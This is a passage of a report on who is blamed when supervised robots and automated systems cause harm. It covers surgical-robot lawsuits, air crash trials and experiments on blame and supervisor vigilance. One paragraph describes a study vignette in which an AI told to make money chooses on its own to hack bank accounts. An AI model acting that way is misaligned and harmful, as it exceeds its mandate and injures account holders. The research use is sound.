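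A patient injured in robotic surgery can usually sue three parties. The surgeon may have used the robot badly or chosen an unsuitable patient for it. The hospital maintains the robot and decides which surgeons may use it, but many American surgeons aren't hospital employees, so it isn't automatically liable for their mistakes. The manufacturer is liable for defects and inadequate warnings, but American courts generally let makers of medical products warn the doctor instead of the patient. Once a manufacturer such as Intuitive has warned the surgeon about a danger, the patient's claim tends to be against the surgeon.

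In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot also had a duty to warn the hospital about its risks. The surgeon who removed Fred Taylor's prostate in 2008 was using the robot for the first time without an experienced colleague supervising him. Intuitive advised beginners to avoid patients with a body mass index above 30 or earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had such surgery. The surgeon tore his rectum, and Taylor had serious complications and died about four years later. The claims against the surgeon and the hospital ended before trial, and a jury cleared Intuitive. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury about the duty to warn the hospital.

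This is sensible because a new surgeon may misjudge whether she is ready. The hospital can require more supervised operations or assign the patient to another surgeon, but only if it knows what the manufacturer knows. The decision makes a manufacturer answerable for what it tells the organisation as well as the person at the controls.

During Roland Mracek's prostate operation in Pennsylvania in 2005, the da Vinci surgical robot showed error messages that the staff couldn't clear, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. Mracek later had bleeding and erectile dysfunction and sued the robot's maker, Intuitive. A federal judge rejected the claim in 2009 because Mracek had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that the fault had caused his injuries, which can follow any prostate operation. An appeals court agreed in 2010. The robot had clearly malfunctioned, but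 the surgeon's takeover made it harder to connect the malfunction with the harm.

Surgeons have also used robots that carry out steps themselves. In the 1990s some German hospitals used Robodoc, a programmed robot that milled the hole in the thigh bone for a hip implant. A patient who was left with nerve damage took her case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled against her in 2006. The judges didn't consider it negligent to use the robot. They thought her doctors should have told her that a new method might have unknown risks, but the doctors had warned her about nerve damage, which was the risk that materialised. With the robot doing the milling, much of the dispute was about the decision to use it and what she had agreed to.

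In 2025 Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a learning robot had carried out 17 steps of a gallbladder removal on each of eight organs from dead pigs. A surgeon overseeing such a robot would have the same problem as the minder. If an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second starts to drift towards an artery 5 millimetres away, she has half a second to stop it. It would then make more sense to pursue the manufacturer for the movement, and the hospital for deciding how closely anyone had to watch. Patients would depend even more on the robot's data to show what happened, because they are unconscious during surgery. But if the manual tells the surgeon to be ready to intervene at any time, lawyers will probably still pursue her first.

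### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the external sensors that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The flight computers also turned off a protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift. The captain was on a rest break. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

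The sensors recovered within about a minute, and the pilots could have got through that minute by keeping the aircraft roughly level. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, with the aircraft already falling fast. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

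France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew had stalled the aircraft after mishandling the sensor problem, as CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports. They also criticised the training, which hadn't prepared crews to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The pilots had far more time than the minder's second and a half, but they didn't understand what was happening, which is why Elish treats them as a moral crumple zone.

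### The pilot in command

International rules make the pilot in command responsible for a flight whether or not she is at the controls. Under American regulations, she is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. She can refuse to take off, and in an emergency she can break almost any flying rule. Few other supervisors have as much power to match their responsibility.

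But a captain's authority covers the flight, not the design of the aircraft or the airline's training. An Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of pitot tube since at least 2002, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer example. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that one of the plane's new subsystems had already worked well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, so the captains of the two aircraft that crashed had final authority over a system they didn't know enough about to control.

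### The trials of Airbus and Air France

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a Paris court found that the companies had been negligent in several ways but acquitted them because nobody had proved that the negligence caused the crash. Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the judge said a "probable causal link" wasn't enough. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but then appealed.

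On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, which considers points of law, so the case may continue for years.

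The courts disagreed about how the pilots' mistakes affected the companies' responsibility. In the 2023 judgment, uncertainty over why the pilots reacted as they did helped to clear the companies. The appeal judges reasoned that the companies had made that reaction likely by failing to prepare crews for a known fault. Their approach is more realistic, but holding the companies "solely" responsible goes too far, because the BEA had good evidence that the pilots flew badly. A jury dividing fault in percentages, as in the Miami case against Tesla, would probably have assigned some to the pilots.

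Prosecutors can't charge the dead, but if the pilots had lived, they might have stood trial beside Airbus and Air France, or instead of them. After an Airbus A320 crashed at an air show in eastern France in 1988, courts convicted the captain, who had survived, of manslaughter. They couldn't have convicted a company, because French law didn't allow it until 1994.

In September a Paris court also convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed the crew as well, and imposed the same maximum fine, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Ice on engine sensors had given false readings to the system controlling the thrust, and the crew didn't react in time as the aircraft slowed.

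Airbus and Air France must each pay less than €1,000 for every person who died, a tiny fine for companies of their size. Civil law matters more to the families' finances. Under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, an airline must compensate a passenger's family up to a fixed sum without proof of fault. To avoid paying more than that, it generally has to show that neither it nor its staff were negligent, so a pilot's mistake doesn't excuse the airline from paying.

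### Which setting does best

| Test | Factories | Operating theatres | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone name a responsible person? | Yes, the employer, but its staff usually can't sue it | Yes, the surgeon | Yes, the captain and the airline |
| Can anyone prove the case? | Often hard, with few witnesses and thin records | Hard without an expert | Easier, because public investigators publish their findings, though criminal causation is still difficult |
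| Did that person have enough knowledge and control? | The employer often did; the worker may not have | Usually, while she controls every movement | The captain had control but sometimes lacked knowledge |
| Does the burden reach someone who can pay and prevent a repeat? | Partly, since compensation is reliable but low | Usually an insurer pays, and a hospital can change who operates | Yes, the airline pays and regulators can change the whole fleet |

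Aviation does best overall, though surgery does better on the third test as long as surgeons control every movement. Aviation does well mainly because the airline has to pay for its pilots' mistakes and because investigators, whose job is to prevent the next crash, look beyond the cockpit. Having a pilot on board is only a small part of the reason. After Flight 447, regulators changed the requirements for speed sensors and for pilots' training years before any court convicted anyone.

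Airlines and governments accept the high cost of crash investigations partly because large crashes are rare and kill many people at once. Search teams took two years to find Flight 447's recorders on the ocean floor, about 4,000 metres down. OSHA spent nearly eight months investigating Wanda Holbrook's death, but a broken leg in a warehouse would probably get much less attention.

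## Experiments on whom people blame

When nobody investigates a robot accident thoroughly, managers, journalists and sometimes prosecutors have to decide whom to blame from a short account of what happened. Psychologists can copy that situation fairly easily with a vignette, a made-up story of a few sentences. They change one detail for some readers and compare the answers. Because they assign the versions at random, they can test whether adding a supervisor changes whom people blame, which Elish could not do with the examples of moral crumple zones she chose.

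### Cars with two drivers

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). In the stories, a car with two drivers hits and kills a pedestrian. The second driver's job is to watch the main driver and step in after an error. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A car with a machine driving and a human watching resembles a Tesla on Autopilot.

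The second driver can fail in two ways. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each driver caused the death. When a driver was a machine, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it.

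After bad interventions, people blamed whichever driver had swerved, almost regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. Missed interventions, in which both drivers get it wrong, are more like the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo. In these cases people blamed the human more in all five studies, but by very different amounts.

| Study | Date | Participants analysed | What was distinctive | Extra points for the human |
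|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 online workers | Included cars with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | May 2017 | 382 online workers | Compared shared cars with ordinary and fully automated ones | 17.5 |
| 3 | November 2016 | 389 online workers | The car had to kill either five people or one | 3.6 |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 online workers | The story looked like a news article | 10.7 |
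| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 people representative of the US | Same article as Study 4 | 2.6 |

Study 1 tested whether adding any second driver, human or machine, reduces blame on the first. When one machine drove and another supervised, the machines received a blame rating of 68. When a human supervised instead, the driving machine received 57.2, although it had driven just as badly. In Study 2, a fully automated car received 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a car that made the same error under human supervision. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the human without blaming the machine less. Their lower ratings for the supervised machines are therefore fairly direct evidence that a human supervisor reduces blame on the machine's side.

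The gap in Study 3 was small because ratings were much lower for everyone, which left less room for a difference. Staying on course killed five people and swerving killed one, but many people don't think it is a mistake to refuse to steer into a bystander.

The drop from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 in Study 5 is too large to be chance. Both studies used the same article and questions and were only two months apart, so the most likely cause is a difference in who took part. The online workers in the first two studies had a median age of about 32, and more than half had a degree. In Study 5, the median age was 49 and 30% had a degree. Compared with the online workers in Study 4, Study 5's representative sample gave the machine about 5 points more and the human about 3 points less.

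The smaller gap in Study 4 than in Studies 1 and 2 is harder to explain because several things changed at once. The story looked like news, the question was only about blame, and by then an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg.

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to excuse manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggest that governments set safety standards instead. They point out that until the 1960s carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars because everyone blamed the driver, and that designs improved only after new laws. This history makes the concern reasonable, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for the prediction. Study 5 also left out the fully automated car, so nobody knows whether the 16-point protective effect of a supervisor in Study 2 would hold in a representative sample.

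Study 1 also suggests that a human supervisor who isn't sure whether the robot has made a mistake can protect her reputation slightly better by leaving it alone. A supervisor who wrongly took over scored about 85, while one who wrongly did nothing scored about 76 and shared the blame with the machine.

### Crashes after a handover

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied crashes that happen after a car tells its driver to take over. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read sixteen accident reports. The reports varied in how long the driver had gone without driving, how hard the situation was (a slightly congested area or a torrential rainstorm), and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. For each report, participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely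 the AI"), with 50 meaning both equally.

The average was 12.5. All sixteen reports averaged below 28, including those in which the driver had only moments to react. Avery then asked another thirty people about the AI's developers instead of "the AI", and thirty more about the company that created it, and the averages were 12.5 and 15.4. In a further group of 35, the answers were about the same whether the question was about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

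The lean towards blaming the driver is so strong that thirty people are enough to establish it, but that is too few to show that people blame the company and the AI equally. With groups that small, the true average for the company could be anywhere from about 5 points below the AI's to nearly 11 above it.

Some of the blame on the driver is also reasonable. In certain reports, the driver had been at the wheel for at least half an hour before the crash, so the car's earlier driving had little to do with it. Participants also learned that the AI had performed well in testing and on the road, and they heard of no flaw in it. In the stories by Awad and colleagues, by contrast, the machine plainly makes a mistake, which may be why people blamed it much more.

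Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias" and tested whether it comes from handovers in general by using a judge instead of a driver. In the scenario, an expert adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge agrees, the man can't pay and stays in jail, and prosecutors later drop the charges. The adviser was an AI for 65 participants and a human for another 65. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), and the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human. They therefore split the fault almost equally between two humans, but put more of it on the judge when the adviser was an AI.

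The 9-point difference is modest, and a judge isn't much like a safety driver. The judge has time to read the file, and in the story the law required her to make up her own mind.

In a last test, 80 people read the version with the AI, and half of them also read that research shows handovers set the recipient up to fail. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it. This is encouraging for anyone defending a supervisor, though the information made the expected answer fairly obvious. Answers also varied more among those who read it, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more as a result. If the same 11-point increase applied to the car crashes, the average would rise from 12.5 to about 24, and the driver would still get most of the fault.

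### Drivers who were paying attention

The experiment in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) included a driver who was watching but had too little time to react, a situation that none of the court cases over supervised cars involved. In the scenario, a car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it doesn't recognise and asks the driver to take over immediately. She fails to, and it crashes. Each of 250 participants read one of five versions. In one, the driver "stays focused on supervising the vehicle". In the other four she has been distracted, briefly or for longer, either because she chose to use the car's screen or because her mind wandered.

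Participants held the driver primarily responsible in all five versions. On a 100-point scale, they rated the manufacturer about 56 points lower than the driver, and the car about 65 points lower. Distraction raised the driver's score by only about 10 points, and it made no clear difference whether she had chosen to look for a podcast or had drifted into thinking about dinner.

The participants in effect applied the third test of accountability sensibly, rating distracted drivers as much less aware of the road and less able to take control. But those ratings had almost no connection with how much responsibility they gave the driver, and they didn't shift any responsibility to the manufacturer when they thought the driver was less able to act.

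Participants whose written comments mentioned flaws in the car's design held the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less. Those who wrote that a car is only a machine tended to hold both less responsible.

### When people blame the machine or its maker

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared blame for automated cars and human drivers that made mistakes in easy and hard situations. People took the difficulty into account but blamed the automated cars more in every case.

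This finding conflicts less with the earlier results than it appears to, because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving, whereas Awad and colleagues put the two in the same car. People can blame a machine more than a human when each acts alone, and still blame the human more when both are present. If so, an unsupervised robot exposes its manufacturer to a good deal of public blame, and assigning a supervisor removes some of it.

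Blame also depends on how much the robot decides for itself. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and others in which people blamed a robot that made its own decisions almost as much as they blamed the human working with it. When the robot in the story was not autonomous, people blamed it about as much as they blamed the surroundings.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this with a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. In the first study, fifty people rated the AI's part in causing the losses at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and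 the person chose to hack the banks. The person's rating was 92 and the AI's about 25. People readily treat an AI as a cause if it chose the method, but they rate a human's part higher when the human does the same thing.

Another of their experiments adds the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company skipped security tests that could have predicted the hacking, and the user left the AI running unsupervised. Participants rated the developer's causal role about as high as the AI's. They scored the user lower than in the story that didn't mention a developer, but scored the AI about the same. In Avery's stories, the company did nothing wrong that readers knew of, and swapping its name for the AI's changed little. A specific failing by the developer seems to matter far more than a mention of the developer.

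People also answer differently when asked who should pay instead of who is to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone can think that the warehouse minder should have pressed the button and still expect the robot's manufacturer to pay for the broken leg.

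### Why a human supervisor attracts blame

Avery's explanation is that people look to blame someone capable of doing wrong. Participants in the bail study rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63 out of 100, the human adviser at 50 and the AI at 18. On this account, people who think a machine can't do wrong will blame the nearest person who can, however poor the machine's advice was.

The evidence for this is weak. Going by the reported p-value of 0.02, perceived moral capacity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in fault. It also doesn't explain why developers and companies escaped blame, since they are people or made up of people. Avery thinks people have to blame the machine before they can blame whoever built it. But in the hacking story, participants gave the AI that chose to hack a blame score of more than 70, and they are unlikely to have thought it had a conscience.

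How human an AI seems may affect blame more than how moral it is. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they think it has a human-like mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that they also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. This matters for Avery's results because Avery used a single scale running from the driver to the AI, so people could only assign more fault to one by assigning less to the other. Awad and colleagues had people rate each party separately, so their finding doesn't have this problem.

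People may also blame a supervisor because she had a chance to act. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more if they know she could in theory have taken control, whether or not she did anything. Their scenarios included surgical robots as well as cars, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*.

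Whether a supervisor had the last chance to prevent an accident doesn't seem to affect blame much. When both drivers erred in the studies by Awad and colleagues, the second driver scored about 7 points lower than the main one in Study 2 and 2 points higher in Study 3, with no reliable difference in Studies 4 and 5. Judging by how Beckers and colleagues' participants treated the attentive driver, it also doesn't seem to matter whether the supervisor had a real chance. The participants were roughly applying Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which can also ignore how little time the driver had. The stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for on high-risk systems could therefore make people blame a supervisor more without making accidents any easier to prevent.

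People sometimes blame those who had no chance to act, so a chance to act can't be the whole explanation. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people about a car that injures a pedestrian. Participants in China and South Korea judged the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom could control the car. They held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the taxi passenger. They thought that anyone who uses a driverless car should foresee what it might do, but they didn't think the owner or the robotaxi passenger had more control than the taxi passenger.

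That expectation is harsh on a robotaxi passenger, who knows almost nothing about the software, but more reasonable for an operating company that has recorded several near misses.

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a crash involving a self-driving ambulance whose crew don't have to touch the wheel or pedals. On an ordinary journey, 62% held the crew most responsible, compared with 56% on an emergency one. About a quarter chose the system or its manufacturer, and the rest chose the fire service. Most of those who named the crew gave them well over three quarters of the responsibility.

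The staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency and felt more anxious about riding in it, but 30 of the 34 named the same party in both situations. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that the staff were thinking of their professional duties. If so, the answers reflect what ambulance crews expect of themselves rather than their view of who could have prevented the crash. One person wrote that they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible. The survey covered only one station, and only one of the 34 had ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

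These explanations can all be partly true, and no single experiment has yet compared them. Together they suggest that people blame a supervisor most when, like a safety driver, she is the only human involved, has a control she could in theory have used, and does a job associated with keeping others safe.

### Where the robot's share goes

A court can't order a robot to pay damages, so a juror who blames the robot has to reassign its share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this. They gave 199 Americans stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the company providing the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked for a new division among the other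 three.

Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the company, but it often went to the user or the victim instead. The user or the victim received it in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted.

The result can cost an injured person money. Suppose a robot causes £100,000 of harm, and a juror puts 10% of the fault on the victim, 20% on the supervisor, 40% on the manufacturer and 30% on the robot. If the robot's 30% all goes to the manufacturer, the victim can still claim £90,000. If the juror spreads it in proportion to the other shares, the victim's share rises to 14.3% and the claim falls to about £85,700. The supervisor's share rises from 20% to 28.6%, without any new evidence about what she did. Florida's law, which makes the automated system itself the operator, might encourage jurors to think this way.

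The stories involved chatbots and similar software, so the figures may not hold for robots. Jurors in the same experiment rarely adjusted their percentages once they knew the financial consequences, for instance that a victim who is half at fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a comparison of real verdicts that suggests that real juries do adjust. Juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing, though those states may differ in other ways.

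They propose letting victims collect the full award from a company that used generative AI carelessly, even if jurors put part of the fault on the user. The EU's product liability rules already protect people hurt by defective robots in this way, though victims' own fault can reduce what they collect.

### A jury that heard the evidence

The jury in *Benavides* gave Tesla 33% of the fault. In Avery's car experiment, the company averaged 15 on a scale where 50 meant equal fault. In Study 5 by Awad and colleagues, the machine side scored about 66 and a human supervisor about 70. If those ratings were shares of fault, the machine's share would be roughly 49%. The jury's figure falls between the two experimental results, though McGee had behaved worse than the drivers in either experiment.

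One verdict can't show which experiment is the better guide, and the jury heard much about Autopilot's design and marketing that vignettes leave out. The hacking experiment suggests that this kind of evidence affects people's judgments, and the $200 million in punitive damages suggests that it strongly affected these jurors. Vignette studies don't ask participants how severely to punish a company, and most give them no reason to punish one severely.

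Jurors also hear the facts disputed, whereas participants reading a vignette are told whether the driver was distracted. In the Uber case, people still disagree about which of two phones Vasquez was looking at. Avery's test suggests that an expert witness on handovers could help a supervisor, but the other side would call an expert too. Discussion among jurors could also help or hurt the supervisor. Avery notes that groups sometimes end up with more extreme opinions than their members started with, but didn't test whether that happens here.

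Jurors may also treat companies differently from individuals. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that the jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct and were suspicious of injured people who sued. She found no support for the idea that juries make companies pay simply because they are rich. Jurors may therefore judge both a manufacturer and its victims more harshly than the participants in these experiments did.

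Vignettes are probably a better guide to what happens before a trial than during one. A manager deciding whether to discipline a robot's supervisor may have only one incident form to go on, and a newspaper reader has a few paragraphs. Prosecutors know much more, but Polk cleared Uber before the NTSB had finished its investigation. If people at this stage blame the supervisor, as most participants in these experiments did, a jury will hear the case against the company only if the victim can afford to bring it.

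## Experiments on whether supervisors can prevent harm

People who read a short account of an accident usually blame the supervisor, even if she was watching and had almost no time to act. Blaming her is fair only if someone in her position could have prevented the harm. Researchers test this by having people supervise a machine and recording what they miss and how long they take to react.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

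Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a Level 2 car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 crossed the centre line. The students had to press the space bar whenever they saw one cross. They missed 1.3% of the first 17 crossings and more than 6% of the last 34. Their average reaction time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

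The students missed 6% even though they knew exactly what to look for and it appeared more than once a minute. Someone supervising warehouse robots may wait months for one to head towards a person, and so might miss more. But the students had nothing at stake, and a real driver might try harder.

Evidence from real cars suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, people drove four partially automated models, including a Tesla. Their ability to detect signals declined faster with the automation on than in manual driving, according to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024). That paper also cites a study in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving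 manually and 64% with automation. In its own simulator experiment, 27 people were more likely to look at roadside billboards, and to recognise the logos afterwards, when the car was driving.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial by an American road safety institute. Later in the trial, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have their hands off the wheel with the automation on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups got worse as they became used to the system, and the third was often distracted from the start.

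Drivers may not notice when automation slows their reactions. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. People in automated cars rated their awareness of the road higher than people who were driving did, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. A supervisor may therefore sincerely believe she was paying attention when she was not.

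Not all driver assistance has this effect. Safe Home Alabama, a road safety organisation, summarises research in which drivers using Level 1 systems looked at the road ahead more, and repeated use didn't impair their responses to emergencies. This may be because a Level 1 driver still has to steer or control the speed herself.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the supervisor fails to act because the machine hasn't alerted her. In a commission error, she follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows that it is wrong. A warehouse system that sounds an alarm whenever a robot detects danger makes omission errors more likely, because the supervisor can start to treat silence as proof of safety.

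The evidence on commission errors comes mostly from studies of people reading a screen. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The evaluation had no comparison group of officers working without the computer, so it can't show how much of the error the computer caused. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that wrong prompts from an AI have led doctors in radiology and pathology to reverse diagnoses they had got right. This gives a clearer measure of the AI's effect, because each doctor's first diagnosis can be compared with the later one.

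Neither setting involves a moving machine. A minder with a second and a half to act has less chance than a radiologist to compare the machine's judgment with her own, which probably makes her more dependent on it. But supervisors don't always err by trusting the machine too much. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and others in which drivers of a partially automated car pressed the button more often for vehicles that had stopped safely. The drivers had become worse at telling real hazards from harmless ones.

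### Losing the skill to take over

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* describes a study in which Casner and others tested airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand but then relied on the autopilot for most of their careers. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact, while the mental skills they needed for flying had declined much more. They lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and had trouble recognising and dealing with failed instruments. The crew of Air France Flight 447 needed these skills when their autopilot disconnected.

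The evidence on car drivers is more limited. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla owners told interviewers that driving an ordinary car now frightened them. They may have lost confidence more than driving ability, and interviews can't distinguish between the two.

Skill matters most when the supervisor has to finish the job herself, as a pilot, safety driver or surgeon does. Someone supervising warehouse robots only has to press a button, so she has little skill to lose. She may never have learned how the robots fail, but that is a problem with her training.

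### How long a takeover takes

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking control when their car asks them to. It defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually steering or braking. The average was 2.72 seconds in an earlier analysis of 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, undistracted young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

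| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Pressing a key when an oncoming car crosses the line (Mishler and Chen) | 1.03 to 1.11 seconds |
| Taking over a real car, from four manufacturers' data (Liang and colleagues) | 1.14 seconds |
| Taking over a car, mostly in published experiments (Liang and colleagues) | 2.72 seconds |
| Time that researchers recommend giving a driver (Liang and colleagues) | 5 to 15 seconds |

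The manufacturers' figure may be lower partly because their drivers were professionals who expected trouble, whereas experimenters often have people watch a film or make a phone call. Drivers also react faster when they have less time, but then they tend to steer or brake too hard.

Drivers need more time to avoid a crash than to take the wheel. Liang and colleagues calculate from the studies that recommend a warning period that drivers need about six seconds on top of their takeover time, or nearly nine in total. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 290 metres in that time. But if the warning comes too early, a driver who sees no reason for it may ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would like cars to predict how long each driver needs and add a margin.

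They also stress that a minority of drivers take much longer than average. If Britain's regulations based the handover period on the average, they would expose the slowest drivers to prosecution as well as danger.

These studies make the warehouse minder's job look easier than it is in one way, because the car signals when it needs help and her robot doesn't. Mishler and Chen's experiment is closer to her job, and their students took 1.1 seconds, less than the 1.5 seconds she has. A fresh minder watching one screen for one known danger could therefore often press the button in time. But if she divides her attention evenly among six screens and catches 98.7% of the dangers on the one in front of her, she catches only 16.4% of all dangers. If her attention fell as far as the students' did, she would catch 15.6%. The company's decision to give her six screens therefore lowers her catch rate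 by more than 80 percentage points, and fatigue lowers it by less than one more.

Remote assistants for driverless cars may need even longer. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* points out that an assistant who is not in the car has to work out what has gone wrong before acting, and that connection delays add to the time.

### A drone with fewer choices

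A machine can help a slow or distracted supervisor by ruling out bad options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the supervisor's sense of responsibility. Each of 274 online participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. After thirty seconds an alarm sounded, and the screen highlighted the cause, such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later, participants had up to seven seconds to choose whether the drone should fly higher, lower, left or right, land at once, or land at a particular place. They could also reject all six actions.

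A simulated AI let some participants choose from all six actions and limited others to four, two or one by greying out the rest. In the first nine emergencies, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it, so participants with one action could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

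Participants with one action decided best and fastest, which isn't surprising since the AI had already picked the right answer. Faas and colleagues found no reliable overall difference in accuracy between those with two, four and six actions. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that participants with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two at the start, but had caught up by the ninth emergency. After a ten-second warning, even participants with a single action took about four seconds to choose it the first time and about three seconds later on.

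The group with one action felt less responsible for the final crash than any other group, and also felt that they had less influence over it and understood it less well. People with two actions felt as responsible as those with six. All four groups rated the developer's responsibility the same, so the most restricted supervisors felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible. According to the paper's abstract, the same was true of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results include a difference between the groups with one action and six. Faas and colleagues didn't ask about the company operating the drone, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

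People rejected every action in only 50 of about 2,740 decisions, according to the paper's counts for each group, or 44 according to its discussion. Faas and colleagues think this was because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. The experiment didn't include cases where the AI wrongly removed a good action, or wrongly left in a bad one when rejecting every action would have helped, so it can't show whether supervisors would resist a faulty AI.

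### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Faas and colleagues say that a person is morally responsible for a crash only if she helped to cause it and understood enough about the situation. Whether she feels responsible depends on whether she thinks she meets those conditions, and she may be wrong.

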